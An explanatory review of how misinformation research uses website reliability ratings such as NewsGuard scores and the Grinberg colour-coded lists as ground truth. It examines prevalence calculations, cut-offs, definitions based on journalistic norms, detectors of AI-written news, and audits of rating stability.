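# Reliability labels for news websites as ground truth in research on misinformation and AI-written news

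## What source labels are and why researchers use them

A source label rates the reliability of a whole news website, and researchers apply that rating to everything the site publishes. Researchers who study misinformation rely on these labels because too many articles circulate online to check each one. In a typical study, a researcher takes a million links shared on social media, looks up each link's site in a table of ratings, and reports what share of the links went to unreliable sites. Other researchers use the same tables to measure how much of the news on reliable and unreliable sites is written by AI. In both cases, researchers usually take the ratings as given.

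### From a shared link to a percentage

Researchers match links to ratings by domain, the part of a web address that identifies the site. They expand shortened links, strip each address down to its domain, and look for that domain in the rating table. They exclude links to social media and video platforms, since no single rating could describe what millions of unrelated users post there, and they usually exclude links to unrated sites too. The prevalence of unreliable sites is the share of the remaining links that lead to them.

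In this invented example, a researcher has five links and a table of site scores from 0 to 100, and counts any site below 60 as unreliable.

| The link leads to | Domain | Score | Class | Likes, comments and shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report on a city budget | harbour-times.example | 95 | reliable | 300 |
| An interview with a minister | northern-post.example | 80 | reliable | 200 |
| A weather forecast | daily-alarm.example | 30 | unreliable | 500 |
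| News about a pop group | idol-fans.example | none | unrated | 900 |
| A home video | a video platform | none | left out | 100 |

One of the three rated links goes to an unreliable site, so the prevalence is 33 percent. Dividing by all five links instead gives 20 percent. Weighting the rated links by reactions gives 500 out of 1,000, or 50 percent.

One project has used all three calculations. In *Iffy Quotient*, Resnick, Ovadya and Gilchrist (2018) introduced a measure of how much attention unreliable sites get among each day's 5,000 most popular links on Facebook and on Twitter. They first divided by all links. In 2019 they dropped unrated links from the denominator, which raised the figures, and in 2023 they began to weight by reactions. They advise comparing the percentages across time and platforms and relying little on the level itself.

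Researchers who drop unrated links assume that unrated sites are unreliable about as often as rated ones. Resnick and colleagues noticed that many popular unrated links led to stories about Korean pop music, which suggests that this assumption is sometimes wrong. Relying on it becomes riskier as coverage falls. Between mid-October and the end of 2022, the unrated share of popular links on Twitter rose from 33 percent to more than half. Publishers who move to a new domain to escape a bad reputation make the problem worse, because their old label does not carry over until a rater notices the move.

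A researcher whose list includes only unreliable sites cannot tell reliable sites from unrated ones, and so has to calculate the share of links to unreliable sites out of all links. *Appendix B* (2022), a supplement to a study of Facebook groups, describes this measure as the number of posts linking to listed sites divided by the number of posts with any link.

Researchers also choose the cut-off. *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (2026) uses the same company's scores as the Michigan project but counts a site as low in credibility only if it scores 39 or below. A site that scores 50 therefore falls below the cut-off in the Michigan project but not in this paper.

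### Why the site is the unit

The obvious reason to use source labels is that rating every article would take too long. The Michigan project takes in up to 10,000 links a day, while one of its two raters, Media Bias/Fact Check, needed about five years to review its first 3,000 sites. Reviewing a site is slow, but the resulting label applies to every article the site has published and will publish until the next review.

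Source labels can also be applied sooner than fact-checks. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) simulated the algorithm that recommends posts on X (formerly Twitter). It labelled posts by the sites they linked to, partly because a recommender has to rank a new post before anyone could have fact-checked its claims. Interventions are less effective when they are delayed. In an earlier simulation by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, removing a false claim within 30 minutes cut its total spread by about 94 percent, compared with 56 percent when it was removed after four hours.

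Fact-checkers also leave most problem sites unchecked. In *CRED-1*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) merged two lists of such sites into a set of 2,672 domains and searched Google's index of fact-checks for each one. They found at least one fact-check for 67 domains, or 2.5 percent. The index held 332 checked claims for the whole set, 52 of them from a single site. A researcher who relied on fact-checks alone would have had no data on the other 2,605 domains.

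The remaining reason is that fake news can be defined by its publisher. Lazer, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *The science of fake news*, proposed that researchers study publishers because the defining element of fake news is "the intent and processes of the publisher". Under this definition, a source label records the property that makes news fake. If misinformation is defined as false claims instead, the label is a proxy, and how well it tracks false claims is an open question.

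Site labels can misclassify individual articles because every article inherits its site's label. In the table above, the link that counts as unreliable leads to a weather forecast, which may well be accurate. The budget report in the Harbour Times would count as reliable even if it were entirely wrong. Resnick and colleagues accept that treating every item from an unreliable site as misinformation overstates the total, but they argue that the overstatement should be fairly stable and so should not distort comparisons. That is reasonable if people share the same mix of stories in the periods or places being compared. If users of one platform share an unreliable site's football results and users of another share its vaccine stories, the platforms can have the same percentage of unreliable links but different amounts of misinformation. Resnick and colleagues also think site labels alone are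 unfit for a platform's decisions about particular items, where each error affects a specific article and does not average out.

### The kinds of label and their makers

Most studies use one of three kinds of label. The simplest is whether a site appears on a list of unreliable sites. An ordered scale rates each site at a level such as high, mixed or low. A numeric score, often from 0 to 100, allows finer distinctions, though researchers frequently group scores into two or three classes. Labels from five makers appear often in this research.

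- NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* describes a company whose journalists score sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria.
- Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that Dave Van Zandt founded in 2015, grades factual reporting on a scale from very high to very low.
- Iffy.news' *Iffy Index of Unreliable Sources*, which Barrett Golding maintains, is a list of bad sites taken from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. It has no connection with the Michigan project beyond the borrowed name.
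- OpenSources grew out of Melissa Zimdars's *False, Misleading, Clickbait-y, and/or Satirical “News” Sources*, a list of about 1,000 sites with tags such as "fake", "satire" and "conspiracy". Zimdars no longer updates it.
- Wikipedia's perennial sources list records what the encyclopedia's volunteer editors have concluded, in public discussion, about sources that come up repeatedly. Its categories run from generally reliable to blacklisted.

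These makers had different users in mind. NewsGuard shows its scores to ordinary readers beside search results, and Wikipedia's editors want to know what they may cite. Golding built the Iffy Index for researchers, and explained in an interview for the Reynolds Journalism Institute's page *Iffy.news* that existing lists were undocumented and full of dead sites. Golding wanted near certainty that every site on the list was unreliable, but did not need the list to include every unreliable site. That aim suits a list of examples better than a measure of prevalence, because each unreliable site missing from the list lowers the count.

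To combine dozens of lists, Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* converts their ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages the results for about 24,000 domains. Every site on a blacklist gets 0, the steps of an ordered scale get evenly spaced values, and staff convert written assessments by hand. This greatly widens coverage, but anyone who downloads only the final score can't see the many small decisions behind it.

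### Ground truth in two studies from 2026

Ground truth means the labels that a study treats as correct when it counts or compares items or trains a classifier. Two studies from the second half of 2026 show how much a study's results can depend on these labels.

In August, Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, tested whether a program could tell how reliable a site is from the other sites shared in the same chats on Telegram, a messaging service. They took 6,106 domains shared in English-language chats and linked those that appeared in the same chats more often than chance would explain. Their ground truth was a score that merges six existing sets of ratings. They used cutoffs of 0.33 and 0.66 to class sites as unreliable, questionable or reliable. Their best program, which used both the links and the text of the articles,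 put 63 percent of the test domains in the right class, compared with 55 percent for one that used the text alone. A classification counted as right if it matched the class given by the merged score, so a program that correctly judges a site is marked wrong if the score is mistaken.

Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues (2026) asked in *Friends as Sensors* whether well-connected Twitter users share more misinformation than others. They compared about 27 million posts by randomly chosen users with 31 million by accounts those users had retweeted, and used NewsGuard's ratings to score the links. The median scores were nearly the same, at 90 and 91.25, and they concluded that connections make no real difference to the quality of the news people share.

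The conclusion rests on the small share of posts that carried a link with a score. These made up 0.81 percent of the random users' posts (roughly 220,000) and 3.49 percent of the others (roughly 1.1 million). That is enough to compare news links, but the links don't capture false claims that people typed out themselves. Angermaier and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that genuine news outlets from Kenya, Nigeria and India were among the most shared sites without a rating.

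### Validity and agreement

Validity is the degree to which a label measures what the study says it measures. A label can lose validity when researchers merge two lists. Zimdars used the tag "clickbait" for sites with exaggerated headlines whose content is "generally credible". When Loth and colleagues combined OpenSources with the Iffy Index, they put clickbait sites in their "unreliable" category, which they define as sites that regularly fail standards of accuracy. A researcher who uses that category to count inaccurate news will include some sites that the original rater thought mostly accurate.

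Agreement is the degree to which different raters give the same sites the same labels. If two raters judge ten sites and match on nine, their agreement is 90 percent. High agreement is reassuring if the raters worked separately and looked at the right things. But if both mark down any site that hides its owner's name, they could match on all ten and still tell us little about which sites publish false stories.

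Some lists also agree because one was copied from or checked against another. The Iffy Index will match Media Bias/Fact Check because it copies from it. When launching the index, Golding also compared it with other ratings, especially NewsGuard's, and removed the few sites on which they disagreed. A later finding that the Iffy Index and NewsGuard agree would therefore be weaker evidence than it looks.

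### AI-written articles and detectors

Studies of AI-written news need to measure whether each article is AI-written, in addition to using the source label. An article is AI-written if a language model, a program trained to generate text, produced all or most of it. This is separate from whether the article is believable, since a model can write an accurate article and a person can write a false one.

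Since sites often do not disclose their use of AI, researchers rely on a detector, a classifier that estimates from the text whether an article is AI-written. Its false positive rate is the share of human-written articles that it wrongly flags, and its recall is the share of AI-written articles that it catches. If 100 of 1,000 articles are AI-written, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent and a recall of 80 percent catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 human-written ones. With 89 articles flagged, the researcher reports a prevalence of 8.9 percent, which is close to the true 10 percent because the missed articles and false flags partly cancel. If only 10 of the 1,000 articles were AI-written, the same detector would flag about 18, and the reported prevalence would be nearly double the true one.

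To compare AI use on reliable and unreliable sites, the researcher runs a detector on articles from both groups and compares the percentages flagged as AI-written. A site's label and the detector's results for its articles are not always independent, because NewsGuard lists undisclosed AI content among the reasons a site may fail two of its nine criteria. Some sites may therefore score lower partly because they publish AI-written articles without disclosing it.

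## The journalistic-norms definition of a reliable site

Many researchers define a reliable site as one that follows journalistic norms, such as naming authors, correcting errors and separating news from opinion. The definition does not depend on how many of the site's articles are true. An unreliable site looks like a news site but ignores these norms.

### Fake news as news without an editorial process

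Lazer and colleagues defined fake news as fabricated information that resembles news in form "but not in organizational process or intent". They wrote that the outlets behind it lack "the news media's editorial norms and processes" for making sure that information is accurate. Researchers can look for signs of an editorial process from outside an outlet, but intent is harder to establish, and the studies that used the definition relied mainly on process.

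The relationship between fake news and false news was unsettled from the start. In their accepted manuscript, Lazer and colleagues called fake news a subcategory of misinformation, which would make all of it incorrect or misleading. In the published article, they wrote only that fake news and misinformation overlap.

These norms are fairly recent. According to Schudson and Zelizer, journalism textbooks of the 1890s could still tolerate invention in a story's minor details, and the first formal code of ethics came from a Kansas editors' association in 1910. Lazer and colleagues trace the norms of objectivity and balance to journalists' backlash against the First World War propaganda they had helped spread and against the corporate public relations of the 1920s. The few newspapers and broadcasters that dominated each market sustained these norms for decades, until the internet made it cheap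 for competitors to enter without adopting them.

### Black, red and orange sites

In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) used this definition to compile lists of sites. They matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to American voter records and studied the political links that the accounts' owners shared or could have seen between August 1 and December 6, 2016. They counted a person as exposed to a link if an account that person followed had posted it.

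They sorted fake news sites into three colour-coded groups. Black sites came from existing lists of sites that fact-checkers, journalists and academics had identified as publishing almost nothing but fabricated stories. The combined list held 382 sites, of which 171 appeared in the Twitter data.

To find red and orange sites, Grinberg and colleagues started from Snopes, a fact-checking website. Snopes links both to pages that spread a false claim and to pages that refute it, so a simple count of links would have flagged the Washington Post. According to their supplement, Snopes typically archives the pages that spread a false claim. Its articles on false or unproven claims held 1,051 archived links, compared with 22 in its articles on verified claims. The archived links led to more than 500 domains. The researchers kept those that had potentially reached at least 1 percent of the Democrats,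 Republicans, independents or other voters in the panel, which left 171 (coincidentally also the number of black sites).

Two annotators then reviewed each site. They noted whether articles had named authors, whether the site had a masthead or author biographies, and whether it invited corrections. They also looked for misleading sensationalism, strong partisanship and commercial interests such as an attached shop, and they read the Snopes articles to judge how serious and how frequent the false claims were. Each site got one of six labels:

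- green, for reasonable and accountable journalism
- yellow, for low-quality journalism
- orange, for negligent or deceptive sites
- red, for sites with little regard for the truth
- satire
- not applicable, for sites such as Amazon

A site's worst failing determined its label. A site with a commercial interest was yellow if its inaccuracies were rare and mild, and red if it published major falsehoods frequently. Of the sites reviewed, 64 were red and 65 orange, and the annotators cleared the other 42.

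The annotators agreed on 60 percent of sites when they used all six labels and on 83 percent when they only had to separate fake news sites from the rest. They settled disagreements by discussion, with a third annotator if necessary. Even afterwards, the distinction between red and orange was hard to apply consistently. Grinberg and colleagues call the Conservative Tribune red in the text of their supplement but list it as orange in a table.

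In this procedure, falsehoods mattered at least as much as norms. The researchers labeled sites black for making up stories. Most red and orange sites became candidates because Snopes had caught them spreading a false claim, and the annotators used norms to decide whether a flawed editorial process was to blame. A site with no named authors and no corrections would usually have gone unlabeled if Snopes had never caught it spreading a false claim. The researchers also labeled 18 sites orange because PolitiFact, another fact-checking website, had listed them as having "some fake news", and they added two sites to the red list after reviewing the 827 most-seen sites.

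The choice of colours has a large effect on the measured prevalence of fake news.

| Sites counted as fake news | Share of exposures to political links |
|---|---|
| Black only | 0.7% |
| Black and red | 3.1% |
| Black, red and orange | 5.0% |

More than half of the exposures came from seven sites, all labeled red or orange. The 5 percent figure therefore depends heavily on a few labels, including the orange label for the Daily Caller.

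Other results depend less on the labels. About 16 people, or 0.1 percent of the panel, accounted for 79.8 percent of shares from fake news sites, and 1 percent of the panel accounted for 80 percent of exposures. Grinberg and colleagues found strong concentration within each colour, so counting only black sites would have led to a similar conclusion. After they excluded the most extreme accounts, fake news sites made up an average of 1.18 percent of the political links in a person's feed.

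They also found that, among people who shared any political links, fewer than 5 percent of those on the left or in the centre ever shared one from a fake news site, compared with 11 percent on the right and 21 percent on the extreme right.

### Training a program on the definition

Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, wanted to detect unreliable sites before they published anything. They reasoned that such a site may look like a newspaper but differ from one in technical details, such as who registered its domain and which company hosts it. They trained a program to sort sites into three classes.

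- Disinformation sites appear to be news outlets that cover politics and current events, but operate in a way that is significantly inconsistent with the norms, standards and ethics of professional journalism. Satire belongs here if readers can't easily tell that it is satire.
- Authentic news sites follow norms such as "attributing authors, maintaining a corrections policy, and avoiding egregious sensationalism". They may be partisan.
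- Non-news sites mainly publish something else and do not claim to be news outlets.

Hounsel and colleagues built the disinformation class by merging lists from fact-checkers, news outlets, Wikipedia and academics, then removing by hand any sites that did not fit their definition. Of the 758 sites left, 575 (76 percent) were already inactive. Some had vanished and others had become spam or malware pages. The researchers used web archives and registration records to reconstruct the technical details of 368 inactive sites. Adding the 183 active sites gave them 551 disinformation sites, alongside 553 news sites and 555 non-news sites.

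They described each site by 33 features. Eighteen concern the domain, such as its age and whether its name contains a word like "herald" or "tribune". Nine concern the security certificate, which lets a browser make an encrypted connection to the site, and six concern hosting. The domain features were the most useful. Disinformation sites often used cheap registrars aimed at consumers, while authentic news sites tended to have old domains and registrars that serve businesses.

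The program did very well on this curated data, with an AUC of 0.95 for disinformation sites. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen disinformation site a higher disinformation score than a randomly chosen site from the other classes. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Hounsel and colleagues then ran the program for five days on live data, where it classified 1,326,151 websites. They hand-labelled 300 sites that had appeared on Twitter, 100 from each class the program had assigned. Of the 100 sites flagged as disinformation, 5 were correctly classified, a precision of 0.05, and the other 95 were false alarms. The researchers still thought the program could be useful, because a person can discard false alarms quickly and the trial had found two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported.

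They offer three possible explanations for the fall. One is that disinformation sites are rare outside the training data. A hypothetical program that correctly flags 90 percent of disinformation sites and wrongly flags 2 percent of all others would flag about 496 disinformation sites and 22 others in the curated data, a precision of 96 percent. Among 100,000 live sites of which 100 are disinformation, the same program would flag 90 correctly and 1,998 wrongly, a precision of about 4 percent.

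Another explanation is age, since older disinformation sites may differ technically from new ones. The last is that the program could have scored well by recognising inactive sites, if their reconstructed details differ from those of active ones. Only about a third of the disinformation sites in the training data were still active, whereas all of the news sites were. Hounsel and colleagues left a test of this, training on active sites alone, to future work.

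The way they chose authentic news sites also did not match their definition of authentic news. They drew 275 sites at random from the "news" category of Alexa, a web directory and traffic-ranking service then run by Amazon, after excluding the 100 most popular. The other 278 came from a directory of local newspapers, television stations and magazines. They removed local sites that did not prominently display news, such as television programme guides. They do not report checking whether each site named its authors or had a corrections policy, so a site could be included because a directory listed it as news.

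Most local newspapers name their reporters, so many of these labels are probably right, and a few wrong ones would hardly change the AUC. But the AUC measures how well the program separates blacklisted sites from sites in news directories, not how well it separates sites that follow journalistic norms from sites that don't.

### How a clause about truth entered the definition

Hanley and Durumeric (2023), in *Machine-Made Media*, use the norms definition to describe the reliable sites in their count of AI-written news. They present it as a quotation from Hounsel and colleagues, but the wording is different. In their version, reliable outlets "generally" follow norms, including "attributing authors and correcting errors", and end up "altogether publishing mostly true information". Hounsel and colleagues wrote nothing about publishing mostly true information. Hanley and Durumeric also leave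 out the condition about sensationalism and replace having a corrections policy, which a reader can look up, with actually correcting errors, which is harder to observe.

*A Golden Age* (Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric, 2023), an earlier paper on links between news sites and conspiracy websites, uses almost the same words without quotation marks. It credits the definition to Hounsel and colleagues, a 2017 study by Zannettou and colleagues, and Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric's own earlier paper on QAnon websites, *No Calm in The Storm* (2021). The clause about truth is therefore at least as old as *A Golden Age* and did not come from Hounsel and colleagues, though it may have come from either of the other two works.

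*A Golden Age* defines a misinformation site as one that both regularly publishes false information and ignores journalistic norms, and an authentic site as one that follows those norms and is mostly accurate. Because of the norms requirement, a site that is mostly accurate but ignores the norms, or follows them but regularly publishes false information, fits neither category.

| Kind of site | Class in Hounsel and colleagues | Class in Hanley and colleagues |
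|---|---|---|
| Follows the norms, mostly accurate | authentic news | authentic news |
| Follows the norms, often false | authentic news | neither |
| Ignores the norms, mostly accurate | disinformation | neither |
| Ignores the norms, often false | disinformation | misinformation |

The list of norms in Hounsel and colleagues' definition is open-ended, so it can fairly be read to include accuracy. On that reading, a site that is often false fails their definition too, contrary to the second row. But a rater who adopts this reading has to judge whether the site's claims are true, which the norms were supposed to make unnecessary.

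Defining reliable sites as mostly accurate also limits what a study can discover, because the label then contains part of the answer to how often reliable sites publish false stories. A definition based only on journalistic norms leaves that question open for researchers to test.

In practice, Hanley and colleagues compiled their 565 authentic sites from existing lists of "reliable" or merely "biased" sites, local papers, and 61 newspapers that had won Pulitzer Prizes. They did not test the sites for norms or truth. They kept the biased sites because they considered them more often hyperpartisan than false. One of these was dailywire.com, which Grinberg and colleagues had labelled orange, so the two groups put the same site in opposite classes even though both defined their classes by journalistic norms.

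### The case for using norms

A rater can see signs of journalistic norms, such as a byline, without knowing anything about a story's subject. In the data behind *Credibility-based Fake News Detection* (2019), true articles had an average of 1.97 named authors and fake ones 0.66. The number of authors correlated with the true or fake label at 0.406, which makes it useful but far from decisive. Articles with exactly one author were split almost equally between true and fake.

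The same norms can apply to publishers of any political leaning. The orange list of Grinberg and colleagues includes both the liberal Palmer Report and the conservative Daily Wire. Their exposure threshold allowed a site to qualify even if it was popular only among Democrats or only among Republicans. The process was not fully neutral politically, however, because the annotators noted whether coverage was especially partisan, and the pool of candidates depended largely on which claims Snopes had chosen to check.

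A rater who relies on journalistic norms does not have to decide whether each claim is true. Lazer and colleagues wanted to avoid the "morass" of judging every story. Grinberg and colleagues avoided most of it, since they needed only some documented falsehoods for each site. That seems a sensible compromise because it takes far less work than checking every article and protects a site from being called fake news merely because it lacks a masthead.

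### Objections and replies

Publishers can imitate journalistic norms. Lazer and colleagues point out that it costs little to build a website that looks like a professional news organisation's. A site can also credit its source accurately on articles it did not report itself. *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers* (2018) describes how the website True Pundit copied 160 articles from the Daily Caller and credited it on all of them.

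Some signs of reliability are harder to fake than others. Heuer and Glassman (2024), in *Reliability Criteria for News Websites*, watched journalists and members of a German state parliament assess live news sites, and identified 11 criteria that people use. They consider six of these difficult to manipulate: content, political alignment, authors, professional standards, the sources used and the site's reputation. They reached this judgement by reasoning and did not test it by trying to fool anyone. For the criterion of authors, it is plausible if the rater looks up the named writer. A publisher can invent a byline in seconds, but it takes much more effort to invent a reporter whose earlier work readers can find elsewhere. A rater who only records whether a byline is present has little protection against invented reporters.

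Hounsel and colleagues offer a different defence, using technical details that are hard to change. A publisher who wants an old domain has to plan years ahead or buy one. Dropping words like "news" from the domain name would make the program less likely to flag the site, but could also make readers trust it less. However, many of these details reflect a publisher's budget more than its editorial standards.

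A site can also sincerely follow the norms, naming its authors and correcting its mistakes, and still mislead readers by choosing its stories too selectively. Reputable sites also make plain errors. Hanley and Durumeric mention that CNET, a technology site, published AI-written articles full of factual mistakes. Defenders of the definition can answer that the norms were never a guarantee of truth, but that they make errors easier to trace and more likely to be corrected. This answer is enough for researchers comparing how publishers behave, but not for those who treat every link to a reliable site as a link to accurate news.

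New and poor outlets raise the opposite problem, because they may be honest but lack the formal features of a reliable site. A local site run by two people might have no masthead or written corrections policy, and might use the cheapest registrar available. Hounsel and colleagues' definition and technical features could both count against such a site. Grinberg and colleagues handle this better, because their method normally required a documented falsehood before a site's norms were examined. This safeguard depends on fact-checkers covering such sites, so it would be weaker in countries with few fact-checkers. Lazer and colleagues themselves note that some countries have never had a robust news ecosystem, so norms that developed in American newsrooms may be a poor standard there.

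Satire fits the definition badly. A satirical site invents stories, imitates the form of news and has no process for ensuring accuracy, so only its intent sets it apart from fake news. Grinberg and colleagues excluded sites that described themselves as satirical if the annotators agreed. Hounsel and colleagues counted satire as disinformation whenever readers could mistake it for real news, partly because some publishers of false stories use a disclaimer in small print to protect themselves. Their rule suits a tool meant to warn readers, but it makes the label depend on the audience rather than on how the publisher works. A researcher measuring prevalence can label satire separately and report the total with and without it.

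## NewsGuard's nine criteria and its cut-off at 60

NewsGuard's analysts judge sites largely by journalistic norms. Five of the nine criteria concern credibility and are worth 75 points in total, and the other four concern transparency and are worth 25. A site earns all or none of the points for each criterion, and it keeps the points for any criterion that does not apply, such as labelling advertisements on a site that has none. NewsGuard calls any site that scores below 60 unreliable, and researchers who need two classes usually use the same cut-off.

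The table lists shortened versions of the criteria, their point values as of April 2026, and the scores for an invented regional site, the Valley Courier.

| Criterion | Points available | What the analyst finds | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | A weekly health column promotes a false cancer cure | 0 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | News reports cite named officials and documents | 18 |
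| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 | The site published four corrections in the past year | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 | Opinion has its own labelled section | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | Headlines match the articles | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | The "about" page names the owner | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 | Sponsored articles look like news | 0 |
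| Reveals who is in charge | 5 | The site names its editor and gives an email address | 5 |
| Names content creators, with contact details or biographies | 5 | Most articles carry only initials | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 65.5 |

A score of 65.5 puts the Valley Courier in the band that NewsGuard calls "credible with exceptions". A researcher who uses the cut-off at 60 would count the site as reliable, even though it fails the criterion that carries the most points, and would count a link to the false cancer cure as a link to reliable news.

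A site that fails on false content can lose another 18 points and still reach 60. Responsible reporting is worth exactly 18, so a site that failed only these two criteria would count as reliable. But NewsGuard lists failing on false content as one reason a site might also fail on responsible reporting. An analyst who failed the Valley Courier on both would give it 47.5, while one who passed it on responsible reporting would give it 65.5 and class it as reliable.

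Sites that publish false content also tend to fail on headlines. Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) audited the company's database in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* and found a correlation of 0.9 between the two criteria. A site that failed only those two would score 68, but one that also failed on responsible reporting would score 50. Most sites that regularly publish falsehoods therefore probably fall below the cut-off, because they tend to fail several criteria at once, but the weights do not guarantee it.

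NewsGuard can also rate an honest site as unreliable. Suppose a two-person site called the Hilltop Bulletin has never published anything false, but it issued no corrections in the past year, mixes opinion into its reports, and does not name its owner, editor or writers. It loses 42.5 points and scores 57.5, so it is rated unreliable. NewsGuard looks for at least one published correction a year from any site that has existed that long, so a small site can fail the corrections criterion by making few mistakes. Poor transparency alone can't push a site below 60, since a site that fails only the four transparency criteria still scores 75.

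Researchers who want to measure false content could avoid both errors by using that criterion alone. According to NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings*, clients receive each site's result on every criterion as well as the total. Using one criterion would lose the finer distinctions of the full score and still depend on an analyst's view of how much false content is "significant".

### How NewsGuard reaches a rating

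A NewsGuard analyst examines the site and drafts a "Nutrition Label" that explains the result on each criterion. If the site seems likely to fail any criterion, NewsGuard tries to contact the publisher before publishing the rating, and includes any relevant reply in the label. At least one senior editor and the company's two chief executives, Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, review every label. Publishers who still disagree can submit a complaint, which NewsGuard posts on its website.

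These checks should catch careless mistakes. But no second analyst scores the site independently, so the process produces no measure of agreement like the 83 percent that Grinberg and colleagues reported for their two annotators.

Consulting publishers also gives them a chance to raise their scores. NewsGuard reports that more than 2,000 websites have improved their practices after engaging with its analysts. This helps readers but makes scores harder to compare over time, because a site that adds a page about its owner gains 7.5 points without changing its reporting. NewsGuard partly limits such gains by giving no credit to sites that correct errors only in response to its review.

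NewsGuard now commits only to updating its ratings "periodically". In 2019, News Literacy Matters' *What is NewsGuard and how does it work* reported that NewsGuard updated them at least every three months. The audit found that NewsGuard reviewed sources every 249 days on average and that scores changed only about every 570 days. If a site's reporting deteriorates soon after a review, its old score could remain in place for most of a year.

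The standard may also have changed. In a court filing, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), NewsGuard described the false-content criterion as whether a publication "repeatedly publishes provably false information". Since April, the official wording has been whether it publishes false or egregiously misleading content "at a significant level". If analysts apply the new wording differently, scores from 2024 and late 2026 are not quite comparable.

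### The audit from 2019 to 2024

Lühring and colleagues compared monthly copies of the database from March 2019 to September 2024 for the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Austria, Australia and New Zealand. According to a summary of the audit on Fabio Giglietto's website, the number of sources grew from 2,375 to 12,288, and the average score fell from 71.8 to 63.6. The average fell because NewsGuard added low-scoring sources, not because it marked down those it had already rated.

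This growth affects measures of prevalence. The same posts can appear to contain more unreliable links when a researcher uses newer ratings, because obscure unreliable sites that are unrated in an early copy of the database are rated unreliable in a later one. The problem may be shrinking, since NewsGuard counted 12,765 rated websites in February 2026, only a few hundred more than the audit had found 17 months earlier.

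The auditors call a country's ratings stable if, over six months, scores change by less than half a standard deviation from month to month and the number of sources grows by less than 5 percent. Ratings for the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Canada were stable by about 2022. Results for the other four countries are more likely to depend on when the researcher obtained the ratings.

About 76 percent of the sources are American, and they score lower than sources elsewhere even after the auditors controlled for time and coverage. *NewsGuard* (2025), a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where Lühring works, gives an average of 57 for the United States, 65 for France, 71 for Italy and 77 for both Germany and Austria. These figures seem inconsistent with the overall average of 63.6, so the two calculations may cover different sets of sources. The institute attributes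 the low American average largely to small partisan sites that lack editorial practices and disclose little about themselves. A tiny site counts as much as a national newspaper, so the average describes the sites that exist more than the news people read.

The auditors also checked by hand for missing sites in the United States, Britain and Germany, and found almost none with substantial traffic. Coverage of smaller sites looks weaker. *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022), a study of the links that politicians post on Twitter, compiled a separate list of rated domains from academic and fact-checking sources. Fewer than half of those domains were in NewsGuard's database in March 2022. This is mainly a problem for studies of obscure sites rather than popular links.

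### When a large site crosses the line

Splitting the scores at 60 seems safe if few sites score close to it and people rarely share those sites. *Misinformation and Polarization around COVID-19 vaccines in France, Germany, and Italy* (2024) justified two classes on the grounds that the scores of the sites shared on Twitter clustered at 60 and above or at 30 and below. Lühring and colleagues name Breitbart, an American conservative site, and Bild, a German tabloid, as examples of sites near the cut-off that can matter a great deal because people share them often.

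To measure the effect, the auditors repeated the study of politicians' links that one of them, Jana Lasser, had led. They scored the same links with six copies of the database from different dates, and then with the ratings in force in the month of each post. The average scores hardly changed, but the percentages of untrustworthy links varied widely. For Republican politicians, the figure was 2 to 3 percent with some copies and 8 percent with another. For Alternative for Germany, a far-right party, it roughly doubled with the 2024 copy, almost entirely because Bild's score had fallen below 60.

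*Multipolar's media culling*, an article in a German magazine hostile to NewsGuard, gives Bild an earlier score of 69.5. Even at that score, a site would fall below the cut-off of 60 if it failed one more credibility criterion, because each is worth at least 10 points.

The percentage moves much more than the average, and an invented example shows why. A group of politicians shares 1,000 links, 50 of them to one popular site. That site then loses 5 points because it stops naming its writers.

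| | Earlier ratings | Later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 920 links to well-rated sites | 90 | 90 |
| 50 links to the popular site | 62.5 | 57.5 |
| 30 links to poorly rated sites | 20 | 20 |
| Average score | 86.5 | 86.3 |
| Share of links below 60 | 3% | 8% |

The change in one site's bylines nearly triples the prevalence of unreliable links. It lowers the average by only a quarter of a point.

Lühring and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use the full score where possible. In slides for a 2025 conference talk, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness*, they suggest that studies needing two classes match each link to the rating in force when someone shared it. They also recommend using annual copies of the database made after a country's ratings stabilized, and checking for major additions and removals.

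Using the full score makes results more stable but harder to interpret. An average of 80 could mean that every link went to a site scoring 80, or that a fifth of the links went to sites scoring 0 and the rest to sites scoring 100. To show how much unreliable news people share, a researcher can also report the percentage of links to sites scoring below several cut-offs, such as 50, 60 and 70, and name any site that accounts for most of the difference between the percentages.

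Matching ratings by date allows for real changes in a site's behaviour, but NewsGuard may record these changes months late. The percentage would then jump when NewsGuard published its new rating, even if the site's reporting had changed long before. A single dated copy of the ratings avoids such jumps by applying one set of judgements to the whole period, but some of those judgements will be wrong for the earlier years. Running the analysis both ways would show whether the choice affects a particular finding.

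### The dispute over political bias

Conservative critics accuse NewsGuard of marking down right-leaning outlets for their politics. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026), a June article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, reported that NewsGuard rated China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, more than twice as reliable as the conservative American outlet Newsmax. NewsGuard also licenses its ratings to AI companies for training chatbots, so any bias in them could spread well beyond its subscribers. Breitbart's account of the article, republished in The Star News Network's *Newsguard Wants to Empower AI Censorship* (2026), presented the comparison as evidence that NewsGuard ranks Chinese state media above centre-right American outlets.

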